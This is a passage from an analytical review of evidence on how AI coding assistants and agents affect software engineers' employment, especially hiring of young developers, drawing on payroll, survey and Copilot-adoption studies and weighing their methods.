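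Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that better AI will remove the outer layers. They argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it for that too, so companies compete on harder decisions that still need people. Delivery needs people because somebody has to be accountable, and laws and professional norms can require this even if the technical reasons disappear. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine but does none of the lifting. They also cite a set of logged sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' commits, though the developers had volunteered and may not be typical.

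They also argue that people will buy much more software as it gets cheaper, and that companies will need more engineers to make it because AI can't replace engineers. They contrast this with farming, where machines wiped out most jobs because people can only eat so much. The amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about 100 million lines of code.

This history shows that demand for software can grow enormously, but it doesn't show that lower software prices caused the growth. Computers also became cheaper and more powerful, and the internet created new uses for software. The growth in code also doesn't show whether e is above 1 today.

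The best evidence on recent demand is mixed. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of them, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumers have limited attention, while businesses still have many processes that software could take over. Their argument is plausible, but the marketplace study can't confirm it because it didn't cover software that companies build for themselves.

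Narayanan and Kapoor also report an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that fits their argument less well. US employment in software work was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so some of the missing workers may have started businesses. If it is right, though, AI has so far left the profession with fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had, even without mass layoffs.

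### When agents review and plan

Agents no longer only write code. If they also speed up the work before and after coding, the human bottleneck that protects engineers' jobs weakens. Suppose coding is 30% of the work and testing and review are another 30%. If both become three times as fast, total time falls to 60% of the original and output rises by 67%, compared with 25% when only coding speeds up. Demirer and colleagues' model gives a similar result, in which a tool that helps at a late stage raises final output more than an equally powerful one that helps only with writing code, because fewer bottlenecks remain after the late stage.

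This had already begun at the company that He and colleagues studied. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer pull requests. The company did not have to undo more changes or make more follow-up fixes afterwards, though these are rough measures of quality and some faults take years to appear.

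Accountability may also require fewer people than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A law could require an engineer to answer for every release without having to read every line, so one person could be responsible for work that five people used to do. Companies may also compete on harder decisions without needing more people to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think that software companies will keep needing engineers, but weaker reasons to think they will need as many.

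### Work that moves between roles

Engineers may also lose work to people in other roles who use AI, or take over some of those people's work. At the company in He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised managers' pull requests by 86%, compared with 27% for engineers below senior level. Managers had made few pull requests before, but they were clearly doing some coding that they used to leave to others.

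Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the prediction that lawyers will build legal software and accountants will build accounting software. They point out that people had the same hopes for the programming languages COBOL and SQL, but the hard part turned out to be good judgement rather than the code. However, agents remove far more of the technical work than COBOL did, so the comparison is only partly reassuring to engineers.

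Job advertisements suggest that employers are changing whom they hire and what the jobs involve. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and scored each for AI exposure, or how many of its tasks current AI could do or speed up. Exposure was lower from late 2023 onwards. Employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for another 39.5%. The postings cover the whole economy, and the analysis can't show that AI caused the changes.

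At technology companies, demand seems to have grown slightly faster for product managers, who decide what to build, than for engineers. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that openings for product managers had risen 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers.

### The rebound in job postings

US software job postings rose almost 15% after Claude Code came out in late February 2025, while postings for all jobs fell 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. In June 2026 software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Many people in 2026 took the recovery as a sign that AI was creating work for engineers.

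Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, they made up 69.3% of all software postings, while entry-level roles made up 4.5%, according to another analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The increase was therefore spread across levels in roughly the same proportions as existing postings, so it doesn't show that employers turned away from beginners. Employment records are a better guide to what has happened to junior engineers.

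Indeed Hiring Lab called the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored" but warned that it doesn't prove cause. Claude Code may not have started the recovery, because few engineers used it at first. At the company in He and colleagues' study, most developers took it up only after the June 2025 order. The size of the recovery also depends on the starting date. In FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a public copy of the index, the figure was 66.0 and falling on 7 February 2025 and 72.1 on 1 May 2026, a rise of only 9%.

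Postings may simply have been recovering from a deep fall. Occupations with high AI exposure lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026 and, on average, regained the most in the last year of that period. Markets that have fallen furthest often recover the most once employers finish correcting their earlier over-hiring. The US tax change of July 2025 may also have helped, but it can't explain why software's share of postings also rose in most of the other large economies Indeed Hiring Lab examined, though not in Germany or France.

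Jobs with AI in the title, which overlap with the senior roles, made up 37% of the increase. AI probably created many of these jobs, but some of the demand comes from companies racing to build AI products. That demand could slow if investors lose interest, and it isn't evidence that cheaper coding has made customers want more software. Employers may also be relabelling ordinary jobs as AI jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of software postings mentioned AI in April 2026.

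Rachitsky reported that openings for engineers at technology companies worldwide had risen 44% since January 2024, while US companies' hiring of software engineers had fallen 17%. Rachitsky takes this to mean that good engineers are getting harder to find, but some of the advertised jobs may not be real, and the two figures cover different sets of companies. Growth in openings had slowed to 2.5% over the year by November 2026.

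US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the 12 months to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Hiring fell partly because fewer engineers resigned, leaving fewer posts to refill. But any increase in demand for engineers from cheaper coding was too small to reverse the decline.

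## Are young programmers losing ground because of AI?

Many of the people shut out by the slowdown in hiring are recent graduates. The best-known evidence that AI is partly to blame comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. "Junior engineers" here means software developers aged 22 to 25, whatever their job title.

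### How the study works

The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. ADP has each worker's year of birth and a job title for about 70% of them. When a title was missing, the researchers used the worker's earlier or later title if they could, and otherwise left the worker out.

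Brynjolfsson and colleagues then gave each occupation an AI exposure score that other researchers had made with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do that. They split the occupations into fifths by score. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants and customer service staff. Cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed fifth. The score measures what AI could do in a job, regardless of whether any employer uses it.

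Finally, they set employment in each combination of age and exposure to 1 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and tracked how it changed. Experienced workers serve as a check, because if demand for everything developers do had collapsed, 40-year-old developers should be losing jobs too.

### A 19% gap from an 11% fall

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Dividing one by the other gives the study's main result:

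0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

If each group had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed group would now have 890 and the other group 1,100. The exposed group is therefore 210 workers, or 19%, short of where it would be if it had kept pace. This gap is larger than the group's 11% fall because nearly half of it comes from growth in other jobs, such as nursing assistant or stock clerk. It doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs were laid off.

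The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025, so the gap has widened. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and 16%, can't be compared directly with the 19% because they came from a different method that adjusted for each firm's overall hiring.

Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Base pay hardly diverged either, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's income.

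Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap to less hiring rather than to more workers leaving or losing their jobs. Since 2022, the separation rate for young workers in the most exposed jobs has fallen at least as much as the rate for young workers in the least exposed jobs.

### The figure for software developers

The 19% covers every exposed occupation. The latest stated figure for developers alone is in the previous version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which reported that employment of those aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% by September 2025 from its peak in late 2022. This figure measures something different from the 19% because it is a plain fall in employment. Employment of young people in less exposed jobs was growing, so the gap between them and young developers must be larger than 20%. However, measuring from a peak makes any fall look as large as possible.

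The decline had not reversed by July 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard showed large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for older groups.

The hiring boom and its end also hit young developers hard, which makes AI's part in their decline especially hard to isolate. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note by the same researchers, says the developers' decline had various causes. Leaving out all computer occupations barely changed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 19.3 percentage points to 19.0. Without technology firms, the gap was 16.6 points. Over-hiring at technology companies therefore can't explain the general pattern, but it could still explain much of what happened to developers.

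### Interest rates, remote work and degrees

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect, such as how easily people can do the work from home. If the gap disappears in such a comparison, that characteristic may be the cause. The table shows the gap in employment growth, in percentage points, between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI for workers aged 22 to 25. It has two columns because the researchers used two sets of firms, one of which they could follow back to 2018.

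| Characteristic held constant | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Accounting for interest rates makes little difference in this test. The jobs most sensitive to rates are in fields such as construction, where AI exposure is low, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make physical goods, so it may miss how higher rates hit software companies in 2022. The test is therefore weaker evidence against an interest-rate explanation for developers than for AI-exposed workers in general.

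Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so an employer whose staff work from home has less reason to hire them. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work, not AI exposure, explained the falling share of juniors among new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and got the opposite result. The disagreement probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles, but nobody has shown which data are right. However, the gap also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

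Education is a much more serious problem for the study. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly graduate jobs, while graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Anything that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, would therefore look like an effect of AI. Holding the share of graduates constant cuts the gap by half in one set of firms and by more than two thirds in the other, where the remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

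The researchers reply that if AI is best at what people learn in college, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. They treat the estimates with and without this control as the two ends of a range.

They also split the occupations by education. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. A slump in graduate hiring can't easily explain that difference. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure made only a small difference. Most software developers have degrees, so the evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment is weakest for the group that includes them.

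### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, challenged the view that the decline began with ChatGPT. They measured unemployment risk in 22 broad groups of occupations by dividing the number of people claiming unemployment insurance by the number employed. The risk began to rise in AI-exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. GitHub Copilot can't explain the early rise, because the risk also rose among office staff, who had no use for it.

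The rise also followed interest rates. Frank and colleagues found no extra effect in the months after ChatGPT's release when they let the effect of AI exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's rate, but they found a large and apparently convincing "ChatGPT effect" when they left the rate out. A study that simply compares exposed jobs before and after November 2022 can therefore attribute to AI an effect of interest rates.

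They also examined the online profiles of 10.6 million people. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates had, and the gap appeared before ChatGPT was released.

These findings contradict the ADP results less than they seem to. Unemployment claims mostly record people who have lost a job, while the ADP gap comes from hiring, and a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim. The claims data also combine all ages. Unemployment risk was unusually low in early 2022, so some of the increase was a return to normal. The data on graduates' first jobs end in December 2024, before coding agents arrived. Frank and colleagues give good reasons not to date AI's effects from November 2022, but weaker reasons to think AI had no effect in 2025 or 2026.

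In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, young people in the jobs most exposed to AI gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work held up better in the pandemic. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss had cancelled the pandemic gain by November 2022. If the decline had only been a correction, it should have stopped there, but they lost another 17 points afterwards.

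That is a good argument against a pandemic correction, though some cause other than AI could have taken over. In their February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that part of the early decline had other causes. Once they accounted for each firm's overall hiring, the decline became significant only in 2024. In SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, other Stanford economists argued that an AI effect was more plausible from that point, because models were still very limited in 2022 but had improved a lot by 2024, and more firms were using them.

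### National surveys and government records

ADP's customers are not a cross-section of American employers. The sample contains few firms with under ten workers and includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. If a graduate joins a new startup instead of a bank, the records don't count that job.

Surveys of the whole population show a smaller gap between the most and least exposed young workers than ADP's data does. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in ADP's data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, where it could have been zero.

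The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps are similar, at 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in ADP's data. Most software companies are in those industries, so ADP's records are probably a better guide for developers than for young workers as a whole. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the 2024 survey and warned users about comparing totals across years, which may explain some of the difference.

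The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, is more up to date, but it reaches only 23 to 48 young developers a month, too few to track. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used the survey to study, as a group, the occupations exposed to generative AI. They measured how far young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind young workers in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers.

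On this measure, young workers showed almost no gap up to June 2025, but a gap of about 12% between July 2025 and September 2026. By then, their employment had not fallen in exposed jobs but had grown about 8% in other jobs, while older workers had done better in exposed jobs than elsewhere. The timing is consistent with an effect from coding agents, which spread in 2025. However, when Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight instead of adding up national totals, the gap shrank to about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

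Meng and Chen also used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, Census Bureau figures on hiring and employment by industry and state. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries fell about 13% from 2021–22 to the end of 2025, while it grew 9% in other industries. Subtracting the corresponding difference for people aged 35 to 44 left a gap of 16%, which persisted when Meng and Chen changed the weighting. So the gap isn't limited to ADP's customers. But these figures are by industry, not occupation, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed and a developer at a supermarket chain may not.

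### Any hiring freeze hits the young first

Suppose a company has 400 developers aged 22 to 25, 100 of each age, who all joined at 22 and stay at the company. Each year 100 turn 26 and leave the age group, and the company hires 100 graduates to replace them. Then, for reasons unrelated to AI, it cuts hiring at every age by 30%, so it takes on only 70 graduates a year. The group shrinks to 370 after one year and 280 after four, a fall of 30%. The number of developers aged 35 to 40 hardly changes, because the company hired most of them years ago.

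If a warehouse makes the same cut but its workers start at 18, everyone who turns 22 over the next four years is already on the payroll, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 doesn't change during that time. Comparing the two employers would show a large gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs, and no gap among older ones, even though AI played no part.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer three replies to this objection. The first is that firms have hired too few young exposed workers to replace those who age out of the group. That doesn't help much, because the same thing happens in the example. The other two replies are better. The gap also appears in jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, though the sample of workers that young is smaller. In both cases, people in exposed and less exposed jobs start work at more similar ages, so a general hiring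 freeze should affect them more equally.

The objection is stronger because similar gaps appeared after earlier recessions, long before generative AI. When Meng and Chen applied their measure to the same industries, they found a gap of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, close to the recent 16%. But in those downturns older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas recently their employment has held steady. The recent gap is also well outside the usual range for periods without a recession. Young people in exposed industries have fared roughly as they would in a recession, while the rest of the economy has not, which fits either AI or an unusually long hiring freeze.

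Meng and Chen also show that separations explain most of the gap if every hire counts, but hiring explains most of it if only people still employed at the end of the quarter count as hires. The difference comes from people who start and leave within the same quarter. These figures therefore don't establish whether employers are mainly hiring fewer people or letting new recruits go quickly, a distinction that matters to graduates.

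### Comparing jobs within the same firm

Firms that employ many young developers may have done badly for reasons unrelated to AI. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month. In August 2025 they reported that employment of young workers had fallen about 11% in the most exposed fifth of jobs relative to the least exposed fifth.

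The result became weaker in the 2026 revision, after the researchers improved how they matched job titles to exposure scores and filled in many missing titles. With their original rules for choosing firms, the gap was about 5% and no longer statistically significant. With looser rules, it was about 7% and significant. Jobs in the second most exposed fifth still showed a gap of 11% to 12%, which is odd if exposure to AI is the cause, since the most exposed jobs should show the largest effect.

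*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, acknowledges that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused. Software developers are in the fifth where the result weakened. But the within-firm comparison can hide a real effect. If a company stops hiring young people for every kind of job because it expects AI to do more of the work, the gap between its exposed and less exposed jobs doesn't change.

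### Codified and tacit knowledge

AI may be hurting 23-year-old developers and not 45-year-old ones because the two groups rely on different kinds of knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught from text, but adds to the value of tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice. A new graduate can write a sorting function or query a database, but so can a coding agent. An engineer who has spent ten years on a bank's payment system also knows which odd-looking code should not be changed at the end of the month.

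To test this, they had an AI model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs with a lot of codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in jobs with a lot of tacit knowledge. When they held education constant, the result for tacit knowledge remained significant, but the result for codified knowledge did not.

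The scores also have a built-in assumption about programmers, because the instructions to the model listed programming as an example of codified knowledge, learned from documentation. And each score describes a whole occupation, while the theory is about differences between beginners and experts within one. The test can't show that the 45-year-old developer kept the job because of tacit knowledge rather than, say, because dismissing experienced people is expensive.

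Better evidence comes from how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a whole task, which it calls automation, or works through it with the model. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that were one standard deviation higher on automation. The difference was under 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point for people in their forties. Collaborative use had no clear link with employment among young people and a small positive link among workers in their forties. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but their estimate was too imprecise to confirm the result.

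### What this kind of comparison can establish

Comparing workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI can rule out causes that affect all occupations or all age groups equally. A general recession would hurt cleaners as well as developers, and a collapse in demand for software would hurt experienced developers as well as beginners. The comparison can't rule out causes that mainly affect young people in graduate office jobs, as a hiring freeze, remote work or a surplus of graduates could.

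The gap also overstates the share of exposed jobs lost when young people take other jobs instead, because each of them shrinks the exposed group and enlarges the group it is compared with. Suppose there are 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and 50 who would have become developers become nursing assistants instead. The exposed group falls to 950 and the other rises to 1,050, so the gap is almost 10%, although only 5% of the exposed jobs have gone.

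The end of the hiring boom most likely started the decline for young developers, and AI has probably added to it since about 2024, though these studies can't establish how much. AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, because the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, but probably not all of it, because the results are weaker after allowing for education and firm-wide hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. But the states that use it most may also be where technology companies over-hired most, which could also explain the drop. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't would be a more direct test, but the researchers can't tell which firms adopted it because ADP hides their identities.

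## What happens to hiring when a firm adopts a coding assistant?

GitHub's sales records show which firms bought Copilot and when, which ADP's payroll data does not. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) combines those records with hiring data for 5,414 multinational firms. The firms average about 8,300 employees and together employ about 38% of the US programming workforce.

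GitHub began selling a version of Copilot for large firms in January 2023. It was a coding assistant rather than an agent, with a chat window for questions about the firm's programs. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms had bought it, usually for most of their technical staff.

The hiring data run from January 2021 to June 2025 and come from Revelio Labs, which builds work histories mainly from LinkedIn profiles. Raymond and Dillon count eight roles as technical, including software, data and cybersecurity engineers. They count workers in the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels (interns, trainees and people early in their careers) as junior, and everyone above those levels as experienced.

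### Firms that bought Copilot were already different

Firms that bought Copilot differed greatly from firms that didn't even before it went on sale, so a simple comparison of their hiring would not isolate Copilot's effect. In September 2022, the future buyers averaged 10,754 employees and the others 4,218. The buyers' workforces had grown 10.5% in a year, about twice as fast as the others', and they were hiring at a higher rate.

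Raymond and Dillon ran the simple comparison to show how it misleads. The buyers had recruited heavily during the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. After November 2022, their technical hiring fell about 10% relative to the other firms because it had further to fall. Their technical headcount still rose about 7% relative to the other firms because most of the people they had recruited were still there. The drop in hiring could be mistaken for evidence that AI destroys jobs, and the rise in headcount for evidence that it creates them.

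Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the reasons for their choice may also affect their hiring. Following each firm from the month it bought Copilot doesn't solve this selection problem, because buyers' hiring was already slowing in the months before they bought it.

### A timetable set before Copilot existed

Before an engineer at a large firm can install a new AI tool, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to check what it does with the firm's code, and getting them all to look at it takes time. All 5,414 firms already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, under contracts that the two sides reviewed about once a year. These reviews were a convenient time to add Copilot because the people who had to approve it were already talking to GitHub's sales staff.

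The researchers used the date GitHub had on file in December 2022 for each firm's first review after Copilot's launch. Suppose two similar insurers have reviews in 2023, one in February and the other in November. Neither chose its date with Copilot in mind, but the first will probably buy Copilot sooner. Both face the same interest rates and the same end to the boom, so if the first insurer's hiring falls behind the second's during 2023, Copilot is a likely cause.

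Raymond and Dillon made this comparison across thousands of firms. They used a form of difference-in-differences, with the firms still waiting for their review as the comparison group.

The review dates were not assigned at random. GitHub's sales staff had tended to sign the largest customers early in the year, so firms with early reviews were somewhat bigger. But firms with early and late reviews were nearly the same in hiring rates, recent growth, industry and the share of software engineers.

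The reviews sped up purchases. In the months before a review, about 4% of the firms without Copilot bought it each month, and this rate didn't rise until the month of the review, when it jumped. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for one.

### From the effect of a review to the effect of Copilot

Most reviews made no difference to whether a firm had Copilot a year later. Suppose 60 of 100 reviewed firms have it, compared with 40 of 100 similar firms still waiting. About 40 of the reviewed firms would have bought it anyway and 40 still don't have it, so the review led only 20 to adopt it. If average hiring is 4% lower at the reviewed firms, and the review affects hiring only through Copilot, those 20 firms must have cut hiring by about 20%.

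Raymond and Dillon did the equivalent calculation with quarterly data, four quarters after the review. They measured hiring in log points, a unit of proportional change in which −0.01 is a fall of about 1%. Technical hiring was 0.073 log points lower at reviewed firms, and the share of firms with Copilot was 21.5 percentage points higher:

−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340, and e^(−0.340) = 0.71

Firms that bought Copilot because of a review hired about 29% fewer technical workers than they otherwise would have. For a firm making the average of about 55 technical hires a quarter, that would mean about 39 instead.

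The 29% estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise and so includes zero. The evidence for the effect of a review by itself is a little firmer. In the monthly data, technical hiring twelve months after a review was 7.6% lower than at firms still waiting, a barely statistically significant difference.

### Fewer hires but no clear rise in separations

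Four quarters after a review, firms had about 14% fewer technical jobs advertised, but the average advertisement stayed up about as long as before. Firms therefore seem to have wanted fewer people, rather than had more trouble finding them.

There was no clear rise in departures. Technical separations were 2.9% higher a year after a review, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. The range is much wider for the firms that bought Copilot because of a review, from a fall of 28% to a rise of 89%. Layoffs could also have risen without raising separations if fewer people resigned.

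Total technical headcount hardly changed in the first year, mainly because a year's hiring is small compared with the existing staff. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 a year, about 2% of the technical staff. The measured fall in headcount was 1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. Applying the same scaling to firms that bought Copilot because of a review gives a fall of about 8%, which is also indistinguishable from zero. The study therefore detected no change in headcount after one year but doesn't rule one out, and a hiring cut that lasted several years would add up.

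### Junior engineers in jobs with the most coding

Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read descriptions of technical jobs that began between 2018 and 2022 and estimate how much of each job was coding that Copilot could help with. The average was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 33% for data engineers and 22% for engineers who test software. The averages for infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and hardware design engineers ranged from 19% down to 5%.

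After a review, junior hiring in the four roles with the most coding dropped by about 16% relative to junior hiring in the other four. This is the study's most precise result, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. Across all eight roles, hiring didn't fall more for junior staff than for experienced staff, nor did hiring of the two groups combined fall more in the roles with more coding.

Adopting Copilot reduces quarterly hiring of junior software engineers by an estimated 40%, with a confidence interval from a 72% fall to a rise of just under 1%. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding. Adoption reduces that share to an estimated 52%. Hiring in the other roles rose slightly, if anything, so some graduates who would have become software engineers may have started as systems or infrastructure engineers instead.

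The result is surprising at first, because experiments usually find that AI speeds up beginners the most. But that doesn't mean a firm will want more beginners. The researchers use a simple identity for any group of workers:

staff needed = share of the work × total amount of work / output per person

Suppose a team needs 100 small fixes a month and each junior engineer makes 10, so the team needs ten junior engineers. If AI doubles their output, the team needs only five, unless it finds more fixes to make. It may need even fewer if experienced engineers use Copilot to make some of the fixes themselves.

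If cheaper software brings in extra work, that work should raise demand for junior and experienced engineers in the same role by the same proportion, so it can't explain why their hiring diverged. The cause must be either a change in who does the work or a bigger gain in output for one of the groups. The data can't distinguish between these two causes, or between savings firms had already made and savings managers only expected.

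### A higher bar for experienced engineers

The study found no clear decline in the hiring of experienced software engineers. It estimates that Copilot reduced their hiring by about 15%, but the effect could be anything from a 56% fall to a 64% rise. That range is too wide to show that their hiring held steady.

Firms became choosier about experienced software engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, the share of newly hired experienced engineers with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. These hires also had about 1.3 more years since their first degree. Junior hires showed no similar change. These figures come from self-reported online profiles, about half of which don't give the year of the degree.

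Hiring of experienced software engineers from outside the firm fell by about 13%, while the number of posts filled internally didn't clearly change. The 13% is the difference between firms that had been reviewed and firms still waiting for a review. The 40% fall for junior engineers is an estimate for firms that bought Copilot because of a review, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Scaling up the 13% in the same way would give a fall of around half, which seems too large to take at face value. The direction of the change matters more than its size. An experienced engineer who has been laid off needs an outside employer and gains nothing when firms fill posts with their own staff.

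Copilot could also have encouraged firms to move work to India, where many already had engineers, because an assistant that explains unfamiliar code is especially useful to someone far from headquarters. Or it could have reduced hiring there, since the tasks firms send abroad may be the well-defined ones that AI does best. Among the 4,509 firms with staff in India, technical hiring after a review was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the firm's home country. Both estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference, and neither suggests a shift towards India.

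### Could something other than Copilot explain the fall?

The calculation works only if a contract review affects hiring solely through Copilot. If firms tended to review their software contracts when they set their annual budgets, hiring might fall after a review even if Copilot didn't exist.

To check this, Raymond and Dillon moved each firm's review date back a year, to before Copilot's launch, and found no statistically significant effect on hiring. This is reassuring but not decisive, because they could follow firms for only two quarters after those dates, and the effect after the real reviews appears mostly in the third and fourth quarters. Technical hiring was about 3% lower two quarters after the earlier dates and about 5% lower two quarters after the real reviews, but these figures are not statistically distinguishable from zero or from each other.

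A test with accountants is more convincing. Nearly all the firms employ them, and a general hiring freeze or a push to buy office AI tools should have affected accountant hiring too, but it didn't fall after a review. Hiring also didn't fall in technical roles with little coding, so a freeze across the whole technical department is an unlikely explanation. Allowing for different trends by firm size and industry barely changed the results.

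The calculation also assumes that Copilot's effect on hiring is the same however long a firm has had it. That is doubtful, because teams take time to change how they work. The 29% is better understood as an average across firms that had used Copilot for different lengths of time, mostly under a year.

Some engineers at the waiting firms were probably already using ChatGPT or other tools. That would make the estimated effect too small, because the waiting firms would be using less AI rather than none. But Copilot had few serious competitors among large firms until mid-2025.

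Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond has received a Microsoft fellowship. It isn't obvious which result Microsoft would have preferred, because a tool that reduces hiring appeals to finance directors but is bad publicity among the engineers who use it. A more practical concern is that other researchers would need GitHub's customer records to repeat the analysis.

The results apply to large, established firms and to an early kind of AI tool. A startup might use the saved time to build more and hire more. Coding agents can do much more of a junior engineer's work than Copilot could in 2023, and they had barely reached large firms when the data ended in June 2025. Agents could reduce junior hiring further, or start to affect experienced engineers. Firms might reverse some of the cuts if they expected too much from AI.

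### Why firms' results don't add up to the whole market

Suppose ten large firms adopt Copilot and together hire 400 fewer junior engineers. If smaller companies, which used to lose these graduates to the large firms, hire 250 of them, the market has lost 150 junior jobs rather than 400. The loss could also exceed 400 if the ten firms use their cheaper software to win customers from competitors, because those competitors may then cut hiring too. Comparing adopters with other firms can't show either effect, because it measures only the difference between their changes in hiring.

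The estimates also weight every firm equally, so a firm with 500 employees counts as much as one with 50,000. The effect on the average engineer could therefore differ from these estimates.

With those cautions, Raymond and Dillon estimated how much of the hiring slump at their firms was due to Copilot. Average technical hiring fell 29%, from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. This fall includes every cause, so its match with the earlier 29% figure is a coincidence. Copilot explains 10% of the slump if every firm's hiring fell only by the average effect of reaching a review. The share rises to 19% when the estimate counts the full effect of adoption, but only for firms that bought Copilot because of a review. It rises to 51% if every firm that bought Copilot reacted as strongly as those firms did.

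The last assumption may not hold, because firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have had bigger plans for new software. Even if it does, about half of the slump came from other causes, such as interest rates and earlier over-hiring. Technical hiring at these firms began to fall in March 2022, ten months before they could buy Copilot.

### Firms that advertised for AI specialists

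*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) covered far more firms but measured adoption less directly. It followed about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, also with Revelio's data. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, and these made up 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

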